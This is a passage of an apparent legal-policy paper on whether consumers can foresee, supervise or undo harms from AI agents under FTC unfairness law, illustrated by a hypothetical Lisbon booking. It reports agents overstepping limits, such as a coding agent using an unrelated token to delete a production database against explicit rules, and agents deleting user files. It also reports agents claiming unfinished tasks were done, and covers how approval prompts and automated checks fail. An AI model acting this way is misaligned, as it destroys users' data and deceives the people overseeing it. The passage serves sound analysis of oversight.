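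The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of regulatory guidance, interpretive rules and other documents*, the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, said that its review of guidance was not necessarily final. The withdrawal did not change the statute, and another regulator had taken a similar view. According to the CFPB, the Federal Reserve found in 2018 that a bank had violated Section 5 of the FTC Act by charging similar fees on purchases it had already approved. Lawyers can still use the circular's reasoning, but they can no longer present it as the Bureau's current position.

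The Bureau's reasoning is also circular, because it defined its subject as fees that consumers would not reasonably anticipate and then concluded that consumers could not reasonably anticipate them. The definition doesn't help with the difficult part, which is deciding which fees belong in that group. Agents also differ from overdrafts in that a bank chooses its processing order and can work out exactly which fees will follow, whereas a provider usually knows only how often its agent fails. The overdraft disputes are therefore closest to cases in which a provider gave the agent a fixed rule that users could not see, such as "always buy the cheapest fare, refundable or not".

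### What agents have done

The best support for the claim that agents are hard to predict comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In early 2026, the team set up six agents and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, on which it could run commands, as well as a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to a group chat.

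The study describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, fell for impersonation and spread damaging claims about people to other agents. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its own email program. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. A user who reads only the agent's final report would then have no reason to suspect a problem.

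These cases show that agents can fail in these ways, but they don't establish how often. The researchers were mostly trying to cause failures, and the agents had almost no restrictions on what they could run. Shapira and colleagues rightly say that a single counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, but a consumer also needs to know whether to expect a failure. Several attacks didn't work, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

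A smaller observation in the study may matter more to whether users can foresee what an agent will do. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents needed a lot of human help to set up email, which sounds easy, although one agent completed the setup by itself after hours of trial and error. They write that the gap between what looks simple to a person and what is difficult for an agent is huge for some tasks and nonexistent for others. People usually predict a helper's mistakes from how hard the job is, but that doesn't work if an agent can carry out a complicated search across airlines and then enter the wrong month.

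The most widely discussed failure outside a laboratory happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database that the company's customers depended on. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes.

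*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a problem with a login credential. It then found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud host, in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume. This erased the production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

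The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway's chief executive replied to him, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible". Like Harvester's engineers, the chief executive had not expected the system to fail this way. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported, and began delaying such deletions by 48 hours.

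PocketOS was a software business, so it should have been better placed than a holidaymaker to foresee trouble. Even so, it is hard to see how Crane could have predicted that a credential problem in a test area would end with the loss of live data. Brinsa notes that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access. A provider would argue that a user who cannot predict what an agent will do may still be able to see how much it could do. Someone who hands over a payment card, for example, knows that the money on it is at risk. That argument is fair where the access is obvious, but it is weaker for PocketOS because the token was in a file unrelated to the task and gave the agent more power than the task required.

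People with more ordinary tasks have since had similar losses. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from an earlier version stored by Dropbox. *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to Cross, the user had told it to change only a test copy.

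The user's argument weakens as this kind of harm becomes more common. In early 2026, few people would have thought of deletion as a risk of asking for help with a document. By the end of the year, someone who had read these stories would have a fairly specific reason to worry. Crane himself called such failures "not only possible but inevitable", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, and a provider's lawyer would quote him. But the test concerns ordinary consumers, and most of them do not follow news about coding tools. Even those who do may not see a deleted database as a warning about asking an agent to renumber pages.

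### Why small error rates add up

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still often fail at the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the task has *n* steps, the probability that every step succeeds is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Suppose the Lisbon booking takes 100 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 37% |
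| 99.9% | about 90% |
| 99.99% | about 99% |

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The result is the chance of a good booking only if every failed step spoils the whole task.

None of this is quite true of real agents. They can notice an error and try again, which raises the success rate, although at PocketOS the agent's attempt to fix a small problem did the damage. An early mistake can also cause later ones, and mistakes may cluster in unusual tasks. Suppose the agent never fails at nine tasks in ten, but each step of the remaining tasks succeeds only 90 percent of the time. The average reliability per step is still 99 percent, but about 90 percent of tasks now succeed instead of 37 percent. Users therefore can't work out how often their bookings will go wrong from a per-step figure alone.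 They would also need to know whether their trip was one of the difficult ones, which they may not be able to tell from the request.

Past experience with an agent is also a poor guide to what it will do. An agent that gets one booking in ten wrong still has about a 35 percent chance of getting ten right in a row, if its errors are independent. A user who has watched it succeed ten times may reasonably feel safe, like the farmer who had opened the cap many times.

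The provider can foresee much more than any one user. If the agent gets 99 percent of whole bookings right, each user can reasonably expect a good trip, but a provider that handles a million bookings can expect about 10,000 bad ones. It cannot tell which users will lose money, but it can predict fairly accurately how many will, and it can learn from complaints what usually goes wrong. This knowledge does not by itself make an injury unavoidable, because the unfairness test depends on what consumers could anticipate. It does mean that the provider could have given a more useful warning than "agents make mistakes".

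### What a warning changes

*International Harvester* is helpful here because the FTC commented on each of several warnings the company tried. In 1958, Harvester sent its dealers a bulletin explaining that opening the fuel cap could make fuel bubble out and start a fire. The FTC thought this might have been adequate if it had reached farmers, but dealers generally did not pass such bulletins on. The 1963 manuals told farmers to leave the cap alone but didn't mention that fuel could erupt, so readers took the advice less seriously. A 1976 decal on the tank began "AVOID FIRES", but it also left out the exact danger and reached few of the older tractors. The company did not write to customers until 1980, when it sent about 630,000 of them a letter that described the eruption of fuel and offered a free cap that prevented it. The program cost about $2.8 million, which the FTC did not consider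 large relative to the injuries.

An effective warning therefore had to name the danger and reach the person who could act on it. The same standard would separate these possible warnings to the Lisbon user:

| Warning | What the user could do about it |
|---|---|
| "The agent may make mistakes." | Nothing in particular, except watch everything or book by hand |
| "Check important bookings." | Look at the ticket, perhaps after the agent has bought it |
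| "The agent sometimes picks the wrong dates, and it buys nonrefundable tickets without asking." | Specify the dates, rule out nonrefundable fares or ask to see the ticket first |

The first two would help a provider somewhat. They make it harder for users to say that they expected perfection, and a court that followed *Davis* closely might think a careful person would have looked further after seeing them. Unlike the fee in *Davis*, though, the particular risk may not be in the terms at all. "Check important bookings" resembles the 1963 manual because it recommends a precaution without describing what could happen. It may be worse than the manual, because checking a nonrefundable booking after the agent has made it is too late to prevent the loss.

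A specific warning can also fail to reach the person who needs it. Railway's technical documentation said that the command the PocketOS agent used would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". But in Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from the same spring, an employee explained to another customer that the 48-hour recovery period described elsewhere in the documentation applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. In Crane's case, the agent issued the command. He had never decided to delete anything, so he had no reason to look up what deletion did.

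This problem will recur whenever agents use systems built for people. An airline may state in large type, just above the purchase button, that a fare is nonrefundable. Someone buying their own ticket would see this just before paying, but if an agent presses the button, the user may never see it and so have no reason to expect the loss.

### The ticket for the wrong date

The wrong-date flight in outcome (a) is much less unusual than a fuel geyser. People who book their own travel sometimes get the date wrong, and so do travel agents and assistants. The provider's argument from general knowledge is stronger here than in the other three Lisbon outcomes, because a user who knows that cheap tickets are often final has a reason to ask to see the ticket before the agent pays for it.

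Users can reply that knowing a mistake is possible is different from having reason to expect this agent to make it. If the provider advertised an agent that could handle a booking from start to finish, and mentioned only that it "may make mistakes", users could reasonably assume that it would get the dates right. Under *International Harvester*, the FTC would have a good argument that users did not appreciate the need for a precaution. It would need evidence of what ordinary users believed, like the farmers' testimony. That evidence might come from surveys, complaints, or the provider's own records of how many users changed their settings after a bad booking. If the provider had instead given the specific warning about dates and nonrefundable tickets, it would be hard to deny that users had reason to expect the mistake, and the case would depend on whether they had a practicable way to prevent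 the purchase.

A user can guard against a mistake without foreseeing its cause. The agent might pick the wrong week because it misread an old email or confused two date formats, but the same precaution would catch either error. Similarly, farmers who knew that opening the fuel cap could cover them in burning fuel had reason to keep it closed, even if they did not understand vapor pressure.

The result would change if the agent bought the wrong ticket in a way that no precaution against wrong dates would prevent. Suppose the user expects the agent to make mistakes and takes the sensible precaution of giving it a card with a $300 limit, but the airline declines the card. The agent then searches the user's email, finds the number of a second card in an old message and spends $1,400 on a nonrefundable fare. As at PocketOS, the agent got around an obstacle by using access that nobody had meant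 it to use. A general warning about mistakes would be a very weak basis for saying that the user should have foreseen that.

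## Whether users can supervise an agent or undo its acts

Expecting a mistake does not help a user who has no practicable way to prevent or undo it. Providers offer several controls for this purpose, and recent studies show how well people use them.

### The controls that providers offer

| Control | How it works | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent waits until the user allows an action | A purchase or deletion that the user can see is wrong | Errors that the prompt does not show, or that the user approves without reading |
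| Spending limit | The card or the software refuses payments above a set amount | Large losses | A wrong ticket within the budget |
| Restricted permissions | The software keeps the agent out of certain accounts, files or tools | Leaks and deletions outside the permitted area | Mistakes inside it |
| Activity log | The software records each step | Nothing directly, but the user may find an error in time to cancel | Acts that nobody can reverse |
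| Pause button | The user halts the agent | Slow mistakes, if the user is watching | Acts that take seconds |
| Undo and backups | The software keeps earlier versions, or holds changes until the user accepts them | Lost or damaged files | Payments, sent messages and leaked documents |

Users can also tell an agent to be careful, but the model may not follow the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her email anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

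Instructions do make a difference on average. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models simulated decisions about buying clothes and booking hotels. When the price was above the user's stated limit, the models went ahead less than 1 percent of the time. The lack of a refund stopped them much less reliably. They held back from 81 percent of nonrefundable hotel bookings when told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, but from only 10 percent when told to just buy the best match. A stated limit of $600 would therefore probably stop an agent from buying a $1,400 fare, but not a $250 ticket for the wrong week.

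In the Lisbon case, the user can restrict the agent's permissions only so far, because it needs the card and the email account to do the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that did more than people had asked without crossing any permission boundary. Agents also look for another route after a user refuses a request, so one refusal may not stop them. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) mentions users who took stronger precautions, such as running the agent on a separate device, setting time limits or keeping it away from sensitive documents. These precautions work partly by giving up some of what the agent can do.

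### What people notice when they supervise an agent

Yan's experiment comes closest to the Lisbon user's situation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, errands and an airport trip. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved the seven extra actions 40 percent of the time. About a third let the agent buy $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. They spent 142 seconds on all eighteen decisions, about eight seconds each.

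No real money was at stake, and some participants may have wanted the insurance, so approving an unrequested extra does not necessarily mean they missed a mistake. Still, participants reported feeling in control in every version, including one in which they wrote standing rules beforehand and then let through more of the extras. A user's sense of control is therefore weak evidence that the controls worked.

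*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people fixed an agent's mistakes. In the study, 36 people were given six short programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the basic checks, but the participants knew that those checks did not cover everything. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that users will learn to supervise agents just by using them.

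Web tasks produced similar lapses. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. On another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained two. Shapira and colleagues likewise caught agents reporting unfinished work as done.

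The researchers then redesigned the display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with the new display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed something.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent it tested. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

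Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session, which is also consistent with behavior outside the laboratory, where Anthropic's users approve 97 percent of individual prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that people exercise judgment when they have something substantial to judge.

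People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of the coding agent let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programmers sitting at their screens, but less so for someone who asks an agent to book a cheap holiday and doesn't watch it work.

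Supervision can help users avoid manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for manipulative web designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had taken and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

This doesn't settle the legal question, because the test concerns what consumers could reasonably do, not what they usually do. A provider can point out that the dangerous command was on the screen and that the testers failed to read it, much as Davis failed to scroll down to the card fee. But Davis had only one box to tick, whereas someone who has approved fifty harmless prompts has learned that reading them is mostly a waste of time, and the provider chose to send that many. If careful reading would catch an error but almost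 nobody can keep it up, the prompt is probably not a practicable means of avoidance.

### What it costs to check

Suppose the Lisbon booking takes 150 actions, and the user needs 15 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 37.5 minutes, while booking the trip by hand might take 40.

| How the user supervises | Time spent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 150 actions for 15 seconds each | 37.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
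| Checks all 150 for 8 seconds each, the pace in Yan's experiment | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Checks three expensive actions for a minute each | 3 minutes | 37 minutes |

The table leaves out the time spent writing the request and fixing anything that goes wrong. Even without that time, checking everything properly uses up nearly all the time the agent was supposed to save. Checking faster saves more, but at that pace Yan's participants let through two in five of the actions they had not asked for. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation".

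The commissioners' 1980 footnote supports that argument, since they thought some precautions too expensive to be practicable. *Davis* weighs against it, because the judges expected a customer to give up the product entirely and did not require avoidance to be "convenient or costless". But the customer in that case would have given up only one credit card and could have applied for another, while a person who must check every action loses most of the benefit of using any agent. Spending 37.5 minutes to save 40 is more than an inconvenience, and a court could distinguish *Davis* on that basis.

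The provider's better reply is that users don't need to check everything. Suppose a wrong nonrefundable ticket costs $300 and the agent buys one in every 100 bookings. The expected loss is $3 per booking. Spending 37.5 minutes on checks to avoid that loss saves the user at most $4.80 per hour of checking. Looking at the ticket for one minute before the agent pays for it saves $180 per hour if the check catches every error, or $90 if it catches half. Most people would think the one-minute check worthwhile, and a court could reasonably expect them to make it.

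Providers can evidently reduce interruptions by having agents ask users selectively. The coding-tool company Cursor says that only about 7 percent of chats in its automatic-review mode interrupt the user. In their simulated purchases, Shimizu and colleagues had a second model check whether the product information answered the user's particular concern, and ask the user only if it did not. This produced about a quarter as many confirmation requests as asking every time. The check did not cover dates or refund terms, so it would not have caught the wrong ticket.

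The reply works only if the provider has put the check in the right place. Users can't pick out the three important actions from 150 in advance, because they don't know what the agent will do. The software can at least detect that it is about to make a payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. That would suit a trip well, since the dates and hotel fit on one screen, provided the agent then keeps to the plan.

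### Undoing what the agent has done

Users cannot always repair the damage an agent causes. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or exposed files, or could do so. Among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that showed whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved permanent loss, 31 percent were easy to repair, and 29 percent took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups.

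People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Anthropic's study of autonomy classified only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, though the classifier was Anthropic's own model and about half the actions were software work. This figure is compatible with the very different one above because it covers everything agents do, not just accidents. Even at 0.8 percent, a task with 150 actions would include about one irreversible action on average, which in the Lisbon booking could easily be the payment.

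Whether a user can repair the harm depends on what the agent did and on the provider's good will. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a refundable hotel room. A nonrefundable fare is lost unless the airline or the provider chooses to pay it back, or the law requires one of them to. Once a stranger has read a passport scan, nobody can undo the disclosure. An agent can also act too quickly for a user to stop it. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, so a pause button would not have helped.

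The user must also find out about the harm in time to undo it. Zhong and colleagues found that most people noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten noticed only later and 8 percent never did. A right to cancel a ticket within a day of booking does not help someone who first looks at the ticket after that day has passed. Under *Orkin* and *Neovi*, a remedy may not count as a way to repair the harm if users do not know about it or must go to great trouble to obtain it.

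Providers can make more acts reversible by delaying them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. They tested it on eleven tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An AI agent booking travel could fill in the booking and wait before paying. The user would still have to check the booking, but only once and before losing any money.

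### Safety settings that are off or hard to find

Users can't necessarily be expected to use a control just because it exists in a menu. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that three had their sandbox, which confines the agent's commands to certain files, off by default. Two had it on by default but would offer to rerun a failed command outside it, and one had no sandbox. Even willing users may struggle to use one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and could find no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

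No court in the leading cases had to decide whether a setting that is off by default counts as a means of avoidance. Their reasoning suggests the answer depends on whether ordinary users would know about the setting, could find it and would see why they needed it. Orkin's unadvertised exceptions did not count as a means of avoidance, and the farmers in *International Harvester* had a fully effective precaution but did not understand its purpose. If the Lisbon provider asks during setup, "Should the agent confirm with you before it pays?", a user who answers no has made a choice. If the same option is three menus deep and nothing reveals that the agent pays without asking, few users would have reason to look for it.

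By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of its coding agent's users had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. Providers might cite this as evidence that people are good at finding settings. But those users were looking for a way to stop annoying interruptions, and users who aren't shown a prompt have no such reason to look for the setting until after the loss.

A user who deliberately turned off a confirmation has a much weaker case, though the result could still depend on what the user understood the choice to cover. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" on a hotel search has not obviously agreed to unapproved payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, not growing trust. If a provider sends so many trivial prompts that people predictably switch them all off, the FTC could argue that the provider itself created the obstacle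 to a free decision.

Providers also choose an agent's defaults. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision instead of an inevitable result of its growing abilities. Treating it this way would help the FTC define the practice narrowly, as the provider's decision to let the agent buy nonrefundable tickets without asking. The CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, already tells businesses in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) to keep a human "actively checking" the decisions of agents they use to deal with customers. The guidance does not address a consumer's own agent, where the customer is the one supervising.

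Automated review complicates the provider's position because it may reduce injuries while leaving users less able to avoid those that remain. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. Judging by its figures, this seems likely to prevent more harm than manual prompts did, but users will have had no part in reviewing the dangerous actions that still get through.

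### The wrong ticket, with and without a confirmation

Suppose the agent stops before paying and displays the dates, the price and the word "nonrefundable", with buttons to approve or cancel. A user who approves the wrong week will probably lose on the "not reasonably avoidable" test. The studies of missed errors are of limited help to this user, because many participants had to find a flaw hidden in code or in a long log, whereas most people know when they can travel and can recognize a wrong date in seconds. The check takes about a minute and comes while the user can still refuse, and it displays the important fact clearly, unlike the terms in *Davis*.

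The details of the prompt could change that result. If it says only "Allow this action?", the user can't see which dates the agent will book. Even a complete prompt is less useful if it appears after forty requests to open web pages. And if the prompt shows May 19 but the agent books May 12, a mismatch like the one between the log and the shopping cart, reading it carefully would not have helped.

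Suppose the agent pays without asking, and the provider offers no way to change this. A spending limit would not help, because the wrong ticket is within the budget. The user could have added "ask me before you pay", and the provider would argue that adding five words is easy. The argument is serious, because cautious instructions made the models in Shimizu and colleagues' tests hold back much more often. But it holds only if users have reason to think the instruction is necessary. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. Their own fifteen annotators were more permissive about hotels, and half of their judgments allowed an automatic booking. If most people expect an agent to check with them before it spends their money, they will not think to tell it to.

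After the purchase, the user may have no remedy except from the provider. If the booking email promised to reimburse the user for any wrong date reported within a week, a user who read the email and ignored the offer would be in much the same position as Davis, who could have had his $59 refunded.

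## Whether handing over a task authorizes what follows

A provider may accept that users could neither predict nor supervise its agent and still argue that they agreed to whatever it did. The Lisbon user signed up for the agent, gave it a card and told it to book. The provider would argue that the wrong ticket therefore resulted from the "free and informed choice" that courts have looked for since *Neovi*.

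The argument depends on what exactly the user agreed to:

| What a user can agree to | In the Lisbon case | What the user knows at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Using the agent | Signing up and accepting the terms | Agents sometimes make mistakes |
| A kind of act | Supplying a card and typing "book it" | The agent will spend money on a flight and a hotel |
| A particular transaction | Approving a ticket for May 12 on the screen | The date, the price and the refund terms |

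In outcome (a), the user agreed to use the agent and to let it buy a trip, but never agreed to the ticket for May 12.

People often give this broader kind of consent, and others can usually rely on it. If it never counted, users would have to approve every purchase. "Book it" therefore has to cover some choices the user would not have made, such as an early departure or a connection in Madrid. But it is much harder to read the instruction as covering a week when the user, according to their own email, had to be at work.

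Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, defend a presumption that people may delegate to an agent whatever online access they have themselves. They see the agent as only a means for the user to exercise a right the user already holds. They direct this argument at websites that block agents, where it has considerable appeal. A provider might use it to argue that the agent's purchases are the user's own, but a user can have the right to buy a ticket for May 12 without having decided to buy one.

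### Children who spent their parents' money

The closest decided case is *FTC v. Amazon*, in which children ran up charges on their parents' accounts. In November 2011, Amazon began allowing purchases inside the apps in its Appstore. Many of the apps were children's games that were free to download. According to the FTC, they prompted children to acquire things like a "boatload of doughnuts" or a "can of stars", which cost real money. Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016) reports that each purchase cost between $0.99 and $99.99, with no limit on the total, and that Amazon kept 30 percent.

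At first, Amazon did not require a password for purchases unless the parent had already turned on parental controls. NPR (2017) reported that by December 2011 the Appstore's director was describing the volume of complaints as "near house on fire". In March 2012 Amazon added a password prompt for purchases of $20 or more, which did not prevent a long series of smaller ones. A year later it was asking for passwords more often, but entering one often allowed an hour of further purchases. Amazon did not start asking account holders for clear consent on its newer devices until June 2014, and the FTC sued the next month.

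In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2014), Amazon first argued that the children had authority to spend the money. Judge Coughenour of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He was "not inclined to extend apparent authority to child users" without better legal support. He also noted that the words "authorized" and "consent" do not appear in Section 5(n), and wrote that an unfair billing case will usually, but not necessarily, involve deception or a lack of authorization. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so it does not bind other courts. If other courts follow it, a provider could not defeat an unfairness claim just by proving that the user had authorized the agent to buy.

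In April 2016 the court ruled for the FTC without a trial. Amazon had argued that a reasonable customer would "identify and sidestep a potential injury". The court answered that most customers did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and that nobody should expect charges in an app labeled "FREE". The words "In-App Purchasing" appeared in small type on the app's description page and linked to an explanation, but they did not look like a link.

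Amazon also said it had refunded customers generously. The court replied that this argument "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", because many customers probably never noticed the charges, and those who noticed lost time pursuing refunds. The law firm Proskauer adds that Amazon's stated policy was not to refund in-app purchases at all, so customers had little reason to ask. Amazon also claimed that customers preferred a seamless experience. The court thought a clear request for permission at the start could be smoother than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts.

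Before the court ruled for the FTC, ICLE, a law and economics research center, predicted that the agency would struggle to show that parents could not avoid the charges, because Amazon offered parental controls called Kindle Free Time. But parents who don't know a game can charge them have no reason to look for a control that stops it.

The FTC wanted Amazon to pay a lump sum instead of inviting claims, as the court recalled in its *Order Granting Amazon's Motion to Stay Monetary Relief*. Both sides appealed parts of the outcome, then withdrew their appeals in April 2017 (Davis+Gilbert, *Amazon, FTC Withdraw Appeal of Decision Holding Amazon Liable for Billing Parents*, 2017). Apple and Google had settled similar cases years earlier. Amazon emailed eligible customers and took refund requests online until May 28, 2018. The FTC (2017) said that more than $70 million in charges might qualify,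 but customers had to request refunds, so Amazon may have repaid less.

### How far an agent resembles a child with a tablet

The parents in *Amazon* had not meant to let their children buy anything, whereas the Lisbon user deliberately gave the agent the power to buy. The court found the injury not reasonably avoidable mainly because customers did not know purchases were possible, and that reason does not apply to an agent whose job is to make purchases. The user would have to claim not to have known something narrower, such as that the agent buys nonrefundable tickets without showing them first. *Amazon* supports that claim only if the FTC defines the practice just as narrowly.

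In two other respects, the Lisbon user has a stronger case than the parents in Amazon. A provider chooses how its agent works, which Amazon could not do with the children who pressed the buttons. Parents can also often guess what their children will do with a game, while users know little about how an agent will interpret a request. However, Amazon took a share of every unwanted purchase and had been warned by thousands of complaints. A provider that earns nothing from a wrong ticket and has seen few of them would be a less obvious target, although Section 5(n) does not require proof of profit.

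For providers, the most useful part of the case is probably the consent screen Amazon introduced in June 2014. Before a customer's first in-app purchase, Amazon asked whether to require a password for all later purchases or allow them without one. The court found that customers were then "clearly informed" about the charges and the scope of their consent, and partly for that reason it refused to order Amazon to change its practices further. By that reasoning, people can validly agree to a class of future purchases without seeing each one.

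A provider could cite this if a user had turned off confirmations during setup. But a parent who said yes to Amazon agreed to purchases, at listed prices, of items the child had selected. An agent can buy something nobody selected, and a user who turns off confirmations has not clearly accepted that risk unless the setup screen mentions it.

### Telephone bills for other people's browsing

In *FTC v. Verity*, a company charged telephone subscribers for what others had done on their lines. A visitor to an adult website could download a program that made the computer's modem call a number in Madagascar, but the call ended at a server in the United Kingdom, which connected the visitor to the site. The fee appeared on the subscriber's bill as an international call, whether or not the subscriber knew about it.

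AT&T billed $29 million for calls to these numbers in about seven months of 2000, compared with $1.6 million in the previous twelve months. After AT&T withdrew, the companies behind the system sent 91,683 bills of their own, and at least 24,986 recipients contacted them about the charges. Callers gave up on 72 percent of their calls to the understaffed help line. Those who got through were told the charges were valid and they had to pay.

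In *Federal Trade Commission v. Verity International, Ltd* (2006), the companies argued that anyone using the computer must have had the subscriber's permission, and therefore had apparent authority to buy on the subscriber's account. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this. Chief Judge Walker wrote that a computer is a multipurpose tool "not primarily understood as a payment mechanism". People do not normally assume that permission to use one includes permission to buy things on the phone bill. He contrasted this with *Towers World Airways*, a 1991 case in which a company had to pay for what an employee bought with a credit card the company had provided. That result rested partly on the customs of the aviation industry.

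Walker discussed authority because the FTC had accused the companies of deceiving subscribers into thinking they had to pay. The companies waived their challenge to the separate finding of unfairness, so he gave no opinion on it. *Verity* therefore helps determine what a person authorizes by handing over a tool, but not what consumers could reasonably avoid.

The decision is little help to the user in outcome (a). A payment card is a payment mechanism, and the user supplied it so that the agent could buy a trip, so *Towers World* is the closer comparison. The decision would help the user much more in the $1,400 case, where the agent paid with a second card number from an old email. An email account, like a computer, has many uses, so someone who lets an agent search messages for free dates has not obviously agreed that it may pay with any card number it finds there.

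### Authority when the agent is software

Agency law governs agents, who act for others, and principals, who give them instructions. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, along with unstated details the agent reasonably understands to be part of the job. Apparent authority protects outsiders. If the principal's conduct leads a seller to believe the agent may make a deal, the principal can owe the seller even if the principal had secretly told the agent not to make it.

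*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with up to $100 to send a document by overnight mail. The assistant has authority to choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable. But an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

In outcome (a), the agent had actual authority to choose an airline and a departure time, but probably not to choose a week that the user's email had ruled out. The airline never saw the email. It received a valid card and the right passenger details, so it could argue that the agent had apparent authority and that the user owes the fare. If a human travel agent had made the same mistake, the user could recover the loss from the travel agent.

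Software has no money and no legal duties, so the user cannot recover anything from it. It also doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to consent to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and its comments treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Riedl and Desai point out that the threat of penalties deters human agents from misconduct but has no effect on software. If a court applied only the rules protecting outsiders, the user would owe the airline and have no agent to recover from.

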